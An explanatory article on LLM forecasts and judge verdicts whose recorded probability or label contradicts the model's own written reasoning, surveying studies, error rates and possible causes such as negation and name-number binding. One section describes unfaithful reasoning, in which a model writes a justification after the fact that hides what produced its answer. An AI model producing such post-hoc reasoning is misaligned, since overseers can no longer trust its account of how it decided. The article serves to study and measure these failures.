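# When a language model's stated probability contradicts its own reasoning: wrong-outcome and reversed answers, and how to detect them

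## What is an inverted probability, and how does it differ from a bad forecast?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text from patterns it learned from a large amount of earlier text. Researchers and companies now use these models to forecast events. The model receives a question about the future, writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. Usually the probability follows from the reasoning, but sometimes the model argues competently that an event is unlikely and then answers 90%, which would have been a sensible probability for the event not happening. In an inverted probability like this one, the evidence and arithmetic may both be fine, but the number is the probability of something other than the event in the question.

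Someone asks a model how likely Team A is to beat Team B in a football match. The model's reasoning about form, injuries and venue supports 25% for a win by A, 25% for a draw and 50% for a win by B, so it should report 25%. If it reports 50%, it has given B's chance of winning. This is a referent inversion, in which the number belongs to another candidate. If it reports 75%, it has given the probability that A does not win. This is a polarity inversion, in which the model reports 1 − p when its reasoning supports p.

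"A does not win" is the complement of "A wins", so it covers a draw as well as a win by B. In everyday speech, people tend to leave out the draw. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) has a carefully worded pair of complements: whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether less than or equal to half will be. The two probabilities must sum to one, but only because "or equal to" includes an even split, the equivalent of a draw in football.

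The draw is also the only reason the two inversions give different numbers here. The three probabilities sum to one, so the complement of a win by A exceeds B's chance of winning by exactly the chance of a draw. When a draw isn't a possible outcome, as in a forecast of which team will advance from a knockout match, the two errors give the same number. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, collected model forecasts of both kinds for the 2026 World Cup. For every match they asked for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes, and for knockout matches they also asked for each team's probability of advancing, which together sum to one. Suppose the 25% chance of a draw splits evenly between the teams after extra time and penalties. A then has a 37.5% chance of advancing and B has 62.5%. A model that records 62.5% for A may have swapped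 the teams or flipped yes and no, and the number alone can't show which.

### What the number should measure

The stated probability is the number that the model records as its answer. The implied probability is the number, or range of numbers, that its written reasoning supports for the event in the question. In the match the text contains a figure, so the implied probability is 25%. More often the text offers something like "unlikely, though not out of the question", and a reader has to settle for a range. (The forecasting literature also uses the term in another sense. For Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the implied probability is the one that prices on a prediction market suggest.)

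A stated probability should be compared with the model's final reasoning, since models change course along the way. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning of an agent, a model that can search and read web pages, on a question about Nigeria's university lecturers. The question was whether their union would declare a nationwide strike that began between October 15 and December 31, 2025, and lasted at least a week. Halfway through, the agent wrote that the condition for Yes had already been met. It then noted that the current strike had begun two days before the window opened, and it gave a final probability of 72%. The earlier claim would support a probability near 100%, but the agent had dropped it, so the 72% doesn't contradict its reasoning.

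A stated probability can be called inverted only if it is clear what the model was asked to estimate. This elicited quantity varies between papers. Yang and colleagues ask for the probability that a proposition will resolve to Yes. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, ask for an answer and the system's confidence in it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, likewise defines confidence as the estimated probability that a chosen answer is correct. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt for the probability of Yes, followed on a separate line by the model's confidence in that probability.

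In the match example, a model that holds the 25/25/50 view should write 25% if the field is for the probability of Yes. If the field is for confidence in its answer, it should write "No" and 75%. If the question was "Who is most likely to win?", it should write "B" and 50%. So 75% and 50%, which are inversions in the first format, are each correct in another. Some numbers are not outcome probabilities. Schröder and colleagues, for example, record each model's overall confidence as a general self-assessment and expressly do not treat it as the chance that the selected outcome is right.

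Prompts can also confuse the two outcomes. A forecasting prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instructs the model that if it is "unlikely the question resolves NO, the probability should be small". But the prompt asks for the probability of Yes, which should be large in that case. This is a human error, and a model that followed the instruction literally would report the probability of No.

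The same terms apply to LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare outputs. A judge's rationale is the text it gives to support its decision, and its verdict is the decision it records, as a label or a score. Under one prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge compares two assistants' responses, writes a short explanation and then prints [A], [B] or, for a tie, [C]. If the judge explains that B's response is better but prints [A], that is a referent inversion. The tie corresponds to the draw, since "A is not better" does not mean "B is better". When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model, the judge is a generative reward model, and a reversed verdict rewards the worse answer.

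### Scoring a forecast against the world

An inverted probability is one that contradicts the model's own written reasoning. This differs from a bad forecast, which is a probability that poorly matches what happens. Standard forecasting tools measure only how well probabilities match outcomes.

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the model reports 25% and A fails to win, the score is (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. If A wins, it is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Yang and colleagues show why this is better than counting correct guesses. Alice and Bob forecast an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice reports 60% and Bob reports 100%. If they had to pick an outcome, both would pick Yes and be right 60% of the time. But Bob's expected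 Brier score is 0.40, worse than Alice's 0.24, because he is overconfident.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If a forecaster gives the first team a 25% chance in each of forty matches and the first team wins about ten, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If the first team wins eighteen, or 45%, the forecasts are off by 20 points. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still forecast poorly. Liptay and colleagues compared four agents on more than 1,400 questions, and the one built on xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best calibration but the worst Brier score. They compare it to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average rate of rain every day without ever looking at a radar.

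Neither measure uses the reasoning. Yang and colleagues store a short rationale with each forecast but score only the probability. A poor score therefore does not show whether the model reasoned badly or reasoned well but gave the wrong probability.

*History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes a forecast that was wrong because of bad reasoning. The question was whether the EU Council would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between mid-October and the end of 2025. The Council had already amended them in February, April, July and September. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 95% on both of two runs, but the Council made no amendment in that period. The agent had noted that the September package was comprehensive and might reduce the need for more, but it overrode that point. The forecast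 was bad but not inverted, because the agent's reasoning favored Yes and its stated probability matched. If the agent had mistakenly recorded 5% after the same reasoning, the answer would have been inverted but would have scored almost perfectly.

### Errors that resemble an inversion

Several other faults can produce a strange number. The examples below use the same match, and the question is always whether A wins.

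| The text supports | The record holds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | referent inversion |
| 25% | 75% | polarity inversion |
| 5%, though such teams win a quarter of the time | 5% | miscalibration |
| 25%, then a reason for caution | 40% | hedging |
| 25% | 2% | copying slip |
| 25%, and the model's answer line also has 25% | 50% | software misreading |

In pure miscalibration, the stated probability agrees with the reasoning. Miscalibration can also make the probability more extreme than the reasoning suggests, but this exaggerates the conclusion without reversing it, because the probability stays on the same side of 50%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that tended to make extreme predictions after standard reinforcement learning. It gave probability 0 to things that were merely unlikely, and in one case wrote "unless I'm missing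 something, the probability is 1". Of its predictions, 39.3% fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% for a version trained with a modified method.

Hedging moves a forecast toward 50% without carrying it over to the other side. Human experts who reviewed an agent's worst forecasts for Liptay and colleagues found that it repeatedly produced a great forecast and then fell back on a more conservative prior. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market to propositions that turned out true, and that forecasts from Meta's Llama 4 Scout stayed hesitant even where the market was nearly certain. When a hedge is deliberate, the text usually contains a reason for it, and the caution is then part of the implied probability. The referent inversion gives exactly 50%, the same number a forecaster who refused to commit would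 give, so only the reasoning can distinguish the two.

In a copying slip, the recorded number is not the model's probability for any outcome. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports eight such slips from an exercise in which a model reviewed and revised the forecasts of nine agents. The reviewing model reached one number in its reasoning and recorded another, nearly always the first digit of the number it had reached. FutureSearch corrected all eight to the value in the reasoning. Inversions also make the recorded number differ from the reasoning, but these eight cases were not inversions.

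Software can create a gap between a model's reasoning and its recorded probability even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose the model writes that A's chance is 25% and B's is 50%, and a program stores the last percentage it finds as A's. The stored value then looks like a referent inversion. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared two programs for extracting a YES or NO from model answers. The older one took the first YES or NO anywhere in the response, while the stricter one required the word to be on its own line or after "Answer:". They disagreed on 28 answers in the main run. A model that read those answers without knowing either result agreed with the strict program on 13 and the older one on 11, and found 4 unclear, so neither rule was reliable on the contested cases. Errors can also arise when one label contains another. The judge in *No Usable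 Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) could answer CORRECT or INCORRECT, and the software there matched whole words. A program that searched only for the letters CORRECT would find them inside every INCORRECT and record each negative verdict as positive.

Existing error lists do not make these distinctions. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which classifies the defects in three models' reasoning, has a category for final answers that contradict correct intermediate work. That category includes inversions, but also copying slips and any other wrong last step, so its count would only set an upper limit on the inversions among the errors it covers.

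### Inverted and unfaithful reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it does not show what produced the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a small model solving a mathematics problem. A proxy for the model's commitment to an answer passed 80% at step 2, but the text did not state the answer until step 6, and the steps between look like a derivation written after the fact. LLM judges have the same problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave them pairs of summaries from a single model, but labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as produced by older machine learning. Under the plain prompt, revealing the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the probability, depending on the judge, toward the decision the labels favoured. A rationale about clarity and coverage could be consistent with such a verdict and still omit the labels' influence.

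Unfaithful reasoning that supports the stated answer is close to the opposite of an inversion, in which the text and the answer disagree. Either can occur without the other. A model might choose B because of the team's reputation alone, write a tactical analysis to justify that choice, and report 25% for A. Its reasoning would be unfaithful, but its probability would not be inverted. Alternatively, the analysis might be what convinced the model that A will probably not win, but the model then puts 75% in a field meant for A's chance of winning. In that case the reasoning is the real cause of the belief, and the error occurs when the model converts the belief into a number. Proof that a model's reasoning is faithful would therefore not rule out inversions.

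### Why a single result reveals so little

Liptay and colleagues point out that a forecast of 20% can be excellent even though the event will still occur one time in five. In the match, A wins one time in four, and when it does, the inverted 75% scores better than the correct 25%.

A miss is also weak evidence of an inversion. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in a hundred is a polarity inversion and that the reasoning is otherwise well calibrated. If the recorded probability for A is 75% and A doesn't win, the odds of an inversion triple, because a sound 75% forecast misses one time in four and an inverted one misses three times in four. That raises the probability of an inversion from 1% to about 3%. A miss at 95% multiplies the odds by nineteen, which raises the probability to only about 16%. The Iran forecast was a miss of that kind, and reading its reasoning was enough to show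 that it wasn't inverted.

Near 50%, even the model's reasoning doesn't help detect a polarity inversion, because the inverted number is too close to the intended one. An inversion moves a forecast of 25% by 50 points but a forecast of 46% by only 8. If the question were about B instead of A, the inversion would have no effect, since B's chance and its complement are both 50%. Referent inversions are similarly hidden when two outcomes are equally likely. A model that was asked about A but gave the probability of a draw would report 25% and be right by luck.

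Ordinary variation in forecasts widens the range around 50% where inversions are hard to detect. Liptay and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of them the forecasts fell on both sides of 50%, with an average standard deviation of 8 points per question, which is as large as the change when 46% is inverted to 54%. That figure includes disagreement between runs from any source, so two runs falling on opposite sides of 50% is not evidence of an inversion. Tests that compare an event with its complement need a tolerance for the same reason. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses a tolerance that lets 50% for an event and 59% for its complement pass, although they add up to 109%. If a model's reasoning supports 45.5% but it records 54.5% for the event, and it correctly records 54.5% for the complement, the total is also 109% and the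 answers pass.

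## How often do models record an answer that their own reasoning contradicts?

Nobody appears to have published a rate at which models' recorded forecasts contradict their reasoning. Measuring this would require reading the reasoning and the recorded probability in the same output, identifying the event the probability refers to, and counting reversals separately from other mismatches. Several recent studies do part of this. The closest count comes from code review, where roughly 2% to 5% of four models' verdicts contradicted the accompanying explanations. The best available figure for forecasts, about one in 500, measures copying errors.

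### Wrong numbers in a forecasting record

FutureSearch corrected the eight copying slips in its study of nine forecasting agents, which tested whether each agent's forecasts on different questions fit together. The questions came from BTF-3, a set of about 1,900 with known outcomes, and the agents researched them in a frozen copy of the web so that they couldn't look up the answers. A reviewing model then went through each agent's forecasts in date order and revised those that made little sense together. For example, an agent might give 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and 7% to Russia invading Austria. These forecasts don't break the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades anyone else in Europe, it will very likely be Austria.

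Agents that needed less revision tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy across all nine agents. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and had the best Brier score. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.04 points and had the worst Brier score.

The eight slips happened when the reviewing model recorded its revisions, and none was a reversal. FutureSearch doesn't give the total number of revisions, which is needed to calculate a rate, but its accuracy results allow an estimate. Nine agents each answered the same 1,430 questions, for a total of 12,870 forecasts. The revisions improved every agent's Brier score, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. FutureSearch gives exact gains for six agents and a range for the other three, so the average gain across all forecasts must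 be between about 0.0014 and 0.0018. The average gain on the forecasts the reviewer changed was 0.0048. Unchanged forecasts gain nothing, so the changed ones must make up about 30% to 37% of the total, or roughly 3,800 to 4,800 revisions. Eight slips among that many is about 0.2%. With so few slips, the true rate could easily be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 0.4%.

That rate covers only the reviewer, not the nine agents whose forecasts it was revising. It also misses some inversions, because it comes from comparing the number at the end of the reasoning with the number in the record. If a model is asked for the probability that A wins, reasons that A will probably lose, concludes "so the probability is 75%" and records 75%, the two numbers match even though the forecast is inverted.

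The size of the revisions puts a loose upper limit on how many inverted forecasts the reviewer repaired. An agent that recorded 90% where its reasoning supported 10% would need an 80-point correction. Revisions to the Opus 5 agent's forecasts came to 0.96 points per question, which allows at most 12 such corrections per thousand questions, even if the reviewer did nothing else. The limit for the Sonnet 5 agent is about 25. The real numbers are probably much lower, since ordinary adjustments must account for much of the movement. However, the reviewer had no reason to change an inverted forecast unless related questions made it look odd, so the limit doesn't cover the inversions it missed. FutureSearch has put every revision for five of the agents online with the reasoning behind it, and anyone looking for inversions could start with the largest revisions.

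### Ratings of the step from reasoning to probability

Yang and colleagues asked models to set out their reasoning in more detail than usual on a sample of events from Prophet Arena, their benchmark of live prediction-market questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well the final probabilities followed from the analysis. On that criterion, a 5 means a reader could derive every probability mathematically from the evidence and the weights the model gave it. A 3 means some of the numbers seem somewhat arbitrary, and a 1 means the numbers have no connection to the analysis.

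| Model | Average score for reasoning-to-prediction alignment |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92 |
| o3 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 3.67 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.58 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.14 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, all scored above 3.3. The other three models scored below 2.6, so on average their probabilities had little support in the text.

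To check Claude's grading, people rated 170 of the predictions with the same rubric, without knowing the model's identity or Claude's scores. On this criterion, their scores differed from Claude's by an average of 0.37 points, the smallest difference among the five criteria. Over 94% of the human ratings were within a point of Claude's.

This is good evidence that the grader applied the rubric as people do, but it doesn't show how many probabilities were inverted. Most low scores probably went to numbers that the model never explained, such as 30% after two vague sentences. A low score of this kind doesn't mean that the model contradicted itself. Rare inversions would also barely lower a model's average score. If one forecast in a hundred were inverted and scored 1 instead of 4, the average would fall by only 0.03, a tenth of the gap between GPT-5 at high and at medium effort. Some inversions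 may even score well, because the rubric measures whether a reader can derive the number, and a reader can derive 75% from a 25% chance of winning by subtracting it from 100%. A careful grader would notice that 75% is the probability of the wrong event, but the rubric doesn't require this check.

A short rationale can make swapped probabilities impossible to detect, as a football match in the same benchmark shows. Before Real Madrid played Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o gave Madrid 70%, a draw 20% and Al Hilal 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same sources and market prices, gave 79%, 13% and 8%. Both rationales describe Madrid as the strong favorite, so a reader would notice if either model had swapped the two teams' numbers. GPT-4o also wrote that Madrid's uncertain line-up slightly raised the chance of a draw. Gemini's rationale doesn't compare a draw with an Al Hilal win, so a reader couldn't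 detect a referent inversion that swapped its 13% and 8%.

### Code reviewers that contradict themselves

A judge's verdict is easier to check against its rationale than a probability is, because a verdict has only two or three possible values and the rationale usually supports one of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of verdicts with rationales. The study used over 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each paired with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1) had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement.

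Each model reviewed every program under three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no. Another asked for a yes or no and then a brief explanation. The longest, called Full, asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. For the two prompts that ask for explanations, GPT-4o then labeled each verdict and its explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, with instructions to ignore whether the code was correct. It also recorded whether each contradiction was a rejection with an explanation that approved the code or an approval with an explanation that faulted it.

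GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and 93% of these were rejections paired with a favorable explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147, of which 88% were approvals, with a "yes" followed by an explanation of what was wrong. Llama had 98 and Mistral 158, and nearly three quarters of each model's contradictions were also approvals. Claude's were split more evenly between approvals and rejections.

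Jin and Chen report these as counts, so the percentages below are estimates. Each model judged two programs for each of about 740 tasks, under two prompts, which gives roughly 2,900 verdicts per model that could have come with an explanation. We can use the reported error rates to estimate how many verdicts of each kind each model gave.

| Model | Contradictions | Share of all verdicts | Share of approvals | Share of rejections |
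|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 3% | 33% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 5% | 15% | 2% |

These rates are probably a little low because the Full prompt requires an explanation only after a "no", so some approvals had no explanation to contradict. If none of the approvals under that prompt had an explanation, the overall rates for Gemini and Mistral would rise to about 6%.

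Overall rates of disagreement look similar across models, but the rates for approvals differ. When these models rejected a program, the explanation disagreed only 1% or 2% of the time. When Llama approved one, the explanation disagreed about a third of the time. Llama rarely approved programs. When asked to explain itself, it rejected 87% to 92% of the *correct* ones, depending on the benchmark. When it did approve a program, its explanation often went back to finding fault. Llama's overall rate of 3% therefore greatly understates the risk for the verdicts that let code through.

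Many of these cases have the form of a polarity inversion, since the recorded verdict is the opposite of the one the text supports. But any slip in a yes-or-no field reverses the answer, whatever caused it. A reviewer who miscopies "yes" can only record "no", whereas a forecaster who miscopies 25% may record 2% or 52%. The count therefore combines true confusions about the question with all other recording errors.

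Some of the answers counted as contradictions may be hedges rather than reversals. Jin and Chen describe Gemini's typical case as a "yes" together with potential defects, and a human reviewer might well approve a program while listing a few worries about it. How many are hedges depends on how strictly the checker separated "this could fail on an empty list" from "this code is wrong".

The checker's own errors matter too, because contradictions are rare. If GPT-4o had wrongly flagged 2% of consistent explanations, it would have produced about 57 false contradictions in its own reviews, nearly all of the 61 it flagged there. Random errors less easily explain why the contradictions were mostly false rejections in one model and mostly false approvals in the other. They could still explain part of this difference, because GPT-4o and Gemini gave different mixtures of verdicts and random flags would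 partly follow that mixture.

A contradiction also doesn't show whether the answer or the reasoning is wrong. These models often reported faults in correct code, so in some of Gemini's contradictory approvals the "yes" may have been right and the criticism mistaken. The counts separate contradictions by direction but not by whether the program worked.

Most of the reviewers' mistakes came from wrong reasoning, and few were reversals. Across the two prompts with explanations, GPT-4o rejected correct programs about 1,090 times. About 57 of its rejections, whether of correct or incorrect programs, came with an explanation that approved the code, so contradictions can account for at most about 5% of its false rejections. Jin and Chen classified the reasons in 4,190 false rejections by the five models. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would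 fail.

#### Order and prompt length

Both prompts require a "yes" or "no" verdict before the explanation, so a contradiction can mean that the model identified a bug only after answering that there was none. Forecasting prompts usually put the reasoning first, as Prophet Arena's standard prompt does. Writing 75% after reasoning to 25% is a different error from giving a verdict before finding the bug, so the code-review rates can't be assumed to apply to forecasting.

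Judges can contradict their own reasoning more often when they write it before the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and a larger model audited whether each critique supported its verdict. Verdicts were more consistent with critiques in seven of eight settings when the verdict came first. A critique written afterwards can adapt to the verdict, so better agreement doesn't prove that the verdict came from better reasoning. But the result does mean that the code-review rates aren't a safe upper limit for judges that reason first.

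The effect of a longer prompt also varied. Jin and Chen break down totals by prompt only for contradictory and unclear explanations combined. When the prompt also asked for a fix, that total rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o but fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini. The sharpest rises were on QuixBugs, which has only 80 programs. Llama's total there went from 4 to 16, and Mistral's went from 2 to 18, more than one in five of its reviews.

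Most of these models are old by now. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, came out in 2025. Current models may contradict themselves much less often, but only testing them would show whether the 5% rate has fallen.

### Harsh comments with generous scores

A rationale can seem to contradict a score when it doesn't. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 high-school students' answers from real mathematics exams. The models had to analyze each student's steps against a marking scheme and then give a score. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers. A second person who graded 50 of the answers never differed from the original expert by that much.

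In one case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and use it in several further steps. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so the rest of the work used the wrong function. Gemini identified this as a "major error" but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. In another case, about a sequence of numbers, Gemini identified that the student had checked only the first few terms, which doesn't prove the general claim, and had added up a series incorrectly. It awarded 10 points out of 14, and the expert awarded 5.

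Gemini's reasoning supported the scores it recorded, though an auditor who saw only "major error" and "11/14" might well report a contradiction. It recorded 11 because it treated the student's later steps as sound given the earlier mistake and awarded partial credit for them, as teachers sometimes do. In the sequence problem, it gave 6 out of 7 points for one part and 4 out of 7 for the other, which adds up to the 10 it recorded. Its grading differed from the expert's in how many points it deducted for the errors. It would have contradicted its reasoning if it had reached 10 and recorded 4.

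Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of Gemini's large disagreements by cause. They attributed 26 to how severely a grader should punish an error, 20 to logical rigor and 18 to missing or unusual steps. Their scheme had no category for a score that contradicted its own rationale, so these counts don't show whether there were any such cases.

### Larger figures that measure something else

Some published mismatch rates are far higher than those for code review, but they use much wider definitions. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested reasoning models on Japanese riddles and counted wrong answers where the correct word appeared literally in the model's written reasoning before its final answer. These cases made up 5.23% of wrong answers, not of all answers, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and 39.34% for Grok 4. A model would count if it thought of the right answer, rejected it for a bad reason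 and confidently gave another, or if it listed ten guesses and picked the wrong one, although neither model would have contradicted its reasoning.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared the quality of models' reasoning with the correctness of their answers. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came from invalid reasoning. When models had to choose the better of two responses, they frequently chose correctly but wrote a flawed critique. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has a huge number, so bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one, whereas guessing between two responses is right half the time. The study judged critiques by how closely they resembled human ones, so its mismatches include critiques that supported the right response for the wrong reasons. Those cases are not inversions,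 because the critique still agrees with the model's choice.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) has a design closer to what counting inversions requires. It gave models a false statement about an image, then had them answer questions about the image. Software extracted the answer each model settled on in its thinking and compared it with the final answer. The study also labeled 3,000 sampled outputs by how the model handled the false statement. One label covered outputs in which the reasoning accepted the statement but the final answer didn't.

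In a comparison like this, extraction errors could outnumber real contradictions if those are rare. When the same software was used on the *final* answers, its output matched their official classification only 90.7% of the time. If it is no more accurate on the thinking, which is longer and messier, software errors alone could produce a few percent of apparent contradictions. A study that expects to find inversions in about 1% of cases therefore needs people to read the ones the software flags.

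Another approach is to ask about an event and its complement separately. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one model put both on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs. But this method compares two answers with each other, and either could still agree with its own reasoning.

### The missing count for forecasts

None of these studies treats reversed or wrong-entity probabilities as a separate category. Forecasting tournaments could show how common they are, since they collect thousands of forecasts and publish detailed reports on them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Its analysis ranks the bots, compares the best of them with professional forecasters and breaks the results down by question type, but doesn't count the bots that argued for one outcome and recorded the probability of another.

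The tournament could probably provide the data for such a count. Metaculus ran 65 of the bots itself with a single prompt, and they forecast on an average of 307 questions each, for about 20,000 forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, the prompt has the bot describe a scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, write a rationale, and finish with a line in the form "Probability: ZZ%". That line doesn't name the outcome, so a reader would need the rationale to tell whether the number is inverted.

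Suppose a fraction *r* of a model's forecasts are inverted and a reviewer reads the rationales for *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding no inverted forecasts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If the reviewer finds none, the upper limit on *r* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for samples of any reasonable size because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

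If a reviewer reads 100 forecasts and finds no inversions, the rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on the forecasts. People rated 170 predictions for Yang and colleagues, which would give a limit of about 1.8% if none were inverted, but the raters weren't asked to look for inversions. A reviewer would have to read about 3,000 forecasts without finding an inversion to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

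The copying slips allow a more optimistic estimate. If FutureSearch compared the two numbers in all of its roughly 4,300 revisions, and none of the mismatches was an inversion, then at most about 0.07% of the revisions were inverted between the end of the reasoning and the record. This estimate doesn't cover models that reach the wrong number earlier and copy it correctly.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the reviewer recognizes every inversion. If the reviewer recognizes only half, which is quite possible because so many forecasts lie near 50% or have vague rationales, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit also applies only to the kind of forecasts in the sample. If the reviewer found no inversions in all 20,000 Metaculus forecasts, the limit on the average rate would be 0.015%, assuming the forecasts were independent. But each bot contributed only about 300 of them, so the limit for any single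 bot would still be 1%. The 65 bots also answered the same questions from the same prompt, so they will tend to misread the same wording, and the limit on the average rate should therefore be higher than 0.015%.

Reading only the worst-scoring forecasts is a sensible way to find examples of inversions, which should be more common there. But it overstates the overall rate and overlooks every inversion that happened to score well.

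## Why does a number become attached to the wrong outcome?

Several known faults in language models could produce an inverted probability, but nobody appears to have shown that any of them does. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as naming a capital city or recalling who likes which food. Only one of the main experiments below used real forecasts, and it measured how early a model settles on its answer. The faults can also combine, so one wrong number may have two causes.

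### Negation

Suppose the question about the football match is "Will A fail to win?" and the reasoning supports 75%. A model that overlooks "fail to" will report 25%, the probability that A wins. This error is a polarity inversion. There is a similar risk with some questions that contain no negative word. For example, a model may treat "Will unemployment remain below 5%?" as a question about whether unemployment will reach 5%.

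Models often overlook a "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" is a good answer and "Madrid" is wrong. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. On average, the eight models repeated the same answer to between 37% and 71% of the negated versions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%.

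Yoon and colleagues also found that, in four of the smaller models, a negative word shifts the activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text, in much the same direction whatever the question. This shift weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote cities in general and a few cities in particular. People seem to recall Madrid first and then rule it out, whereas the models adjust the strength of competing answers, and if the adjustment is too small, Madrid remains the top answer. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If probabilities work the same way, negation will cause the most inversions where the model is most confident, and inverting those forecasts changes them the most.

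These rates may not carry over to forecasting. People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably read the "not" as a typo, whereas "Will A fail to win?" is an ordinary question with a single right probability. The experiment also tested only four ways of adding a negative, and "fail to" and "remain below" weren't among them.

Negative questions can also be difficult because they seem to invite a yes, as in "Is it not correct that A will win?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests inferences about probability words, warns that this wording can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. It therefore includes pairs with more neutral wording, which begin "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". A model that answers yes to the leading version may have processed the "not" correctly but agreed because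 of the question's tone.

Double negatives give a model two chances to get the direction wrong. For example, "It is unlikely that A will fail to win" means that A will probably win. If a model misses each negative independently with probability *m*, it gets the direction wrong only when it misses exactly one, because two misses cancel. This happens with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). At *m* = 5%, that is 9.5%, nearly twice the rate for a single negative.

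### Matching names to numbers

Suppose a model is asked for the probability of A, and its reasoning gives A 25% and B 50%. Its last step is to retrieve the number that goes with A. Researchers call the link between a name and its attribute a binding. If the model retrieves the number bound to B instead, the error is a referent inversion. If the reasoning gives one number for Yes and another for No, retrieving the wrong one is a polarity inversion.

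Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three ways models recall which items in a prompt go together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model can use the pair's position in the list, the word "pie" itself, or a direct pointer to "Ann" that it formed earlier. To separate the three, they copied activations between prompts designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In lists of 20 entries, position controlled the answer for entries at the beginning and end. For entries in the middle, position explained only about 20% of a small model's answers and often pointed to an entry near the correct one.

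The experiment deliberately interfered with the models, and the other two mechanisms normally compensate, so it doesn't show how often models pick a neighbor without that interference. But it suggests that if a model forecasts a party nomination with 20 candidates and gives one of them the wrong number, that number probably belongs to someone nearby in the list. Such mistakes are most likely in the middle of the list.

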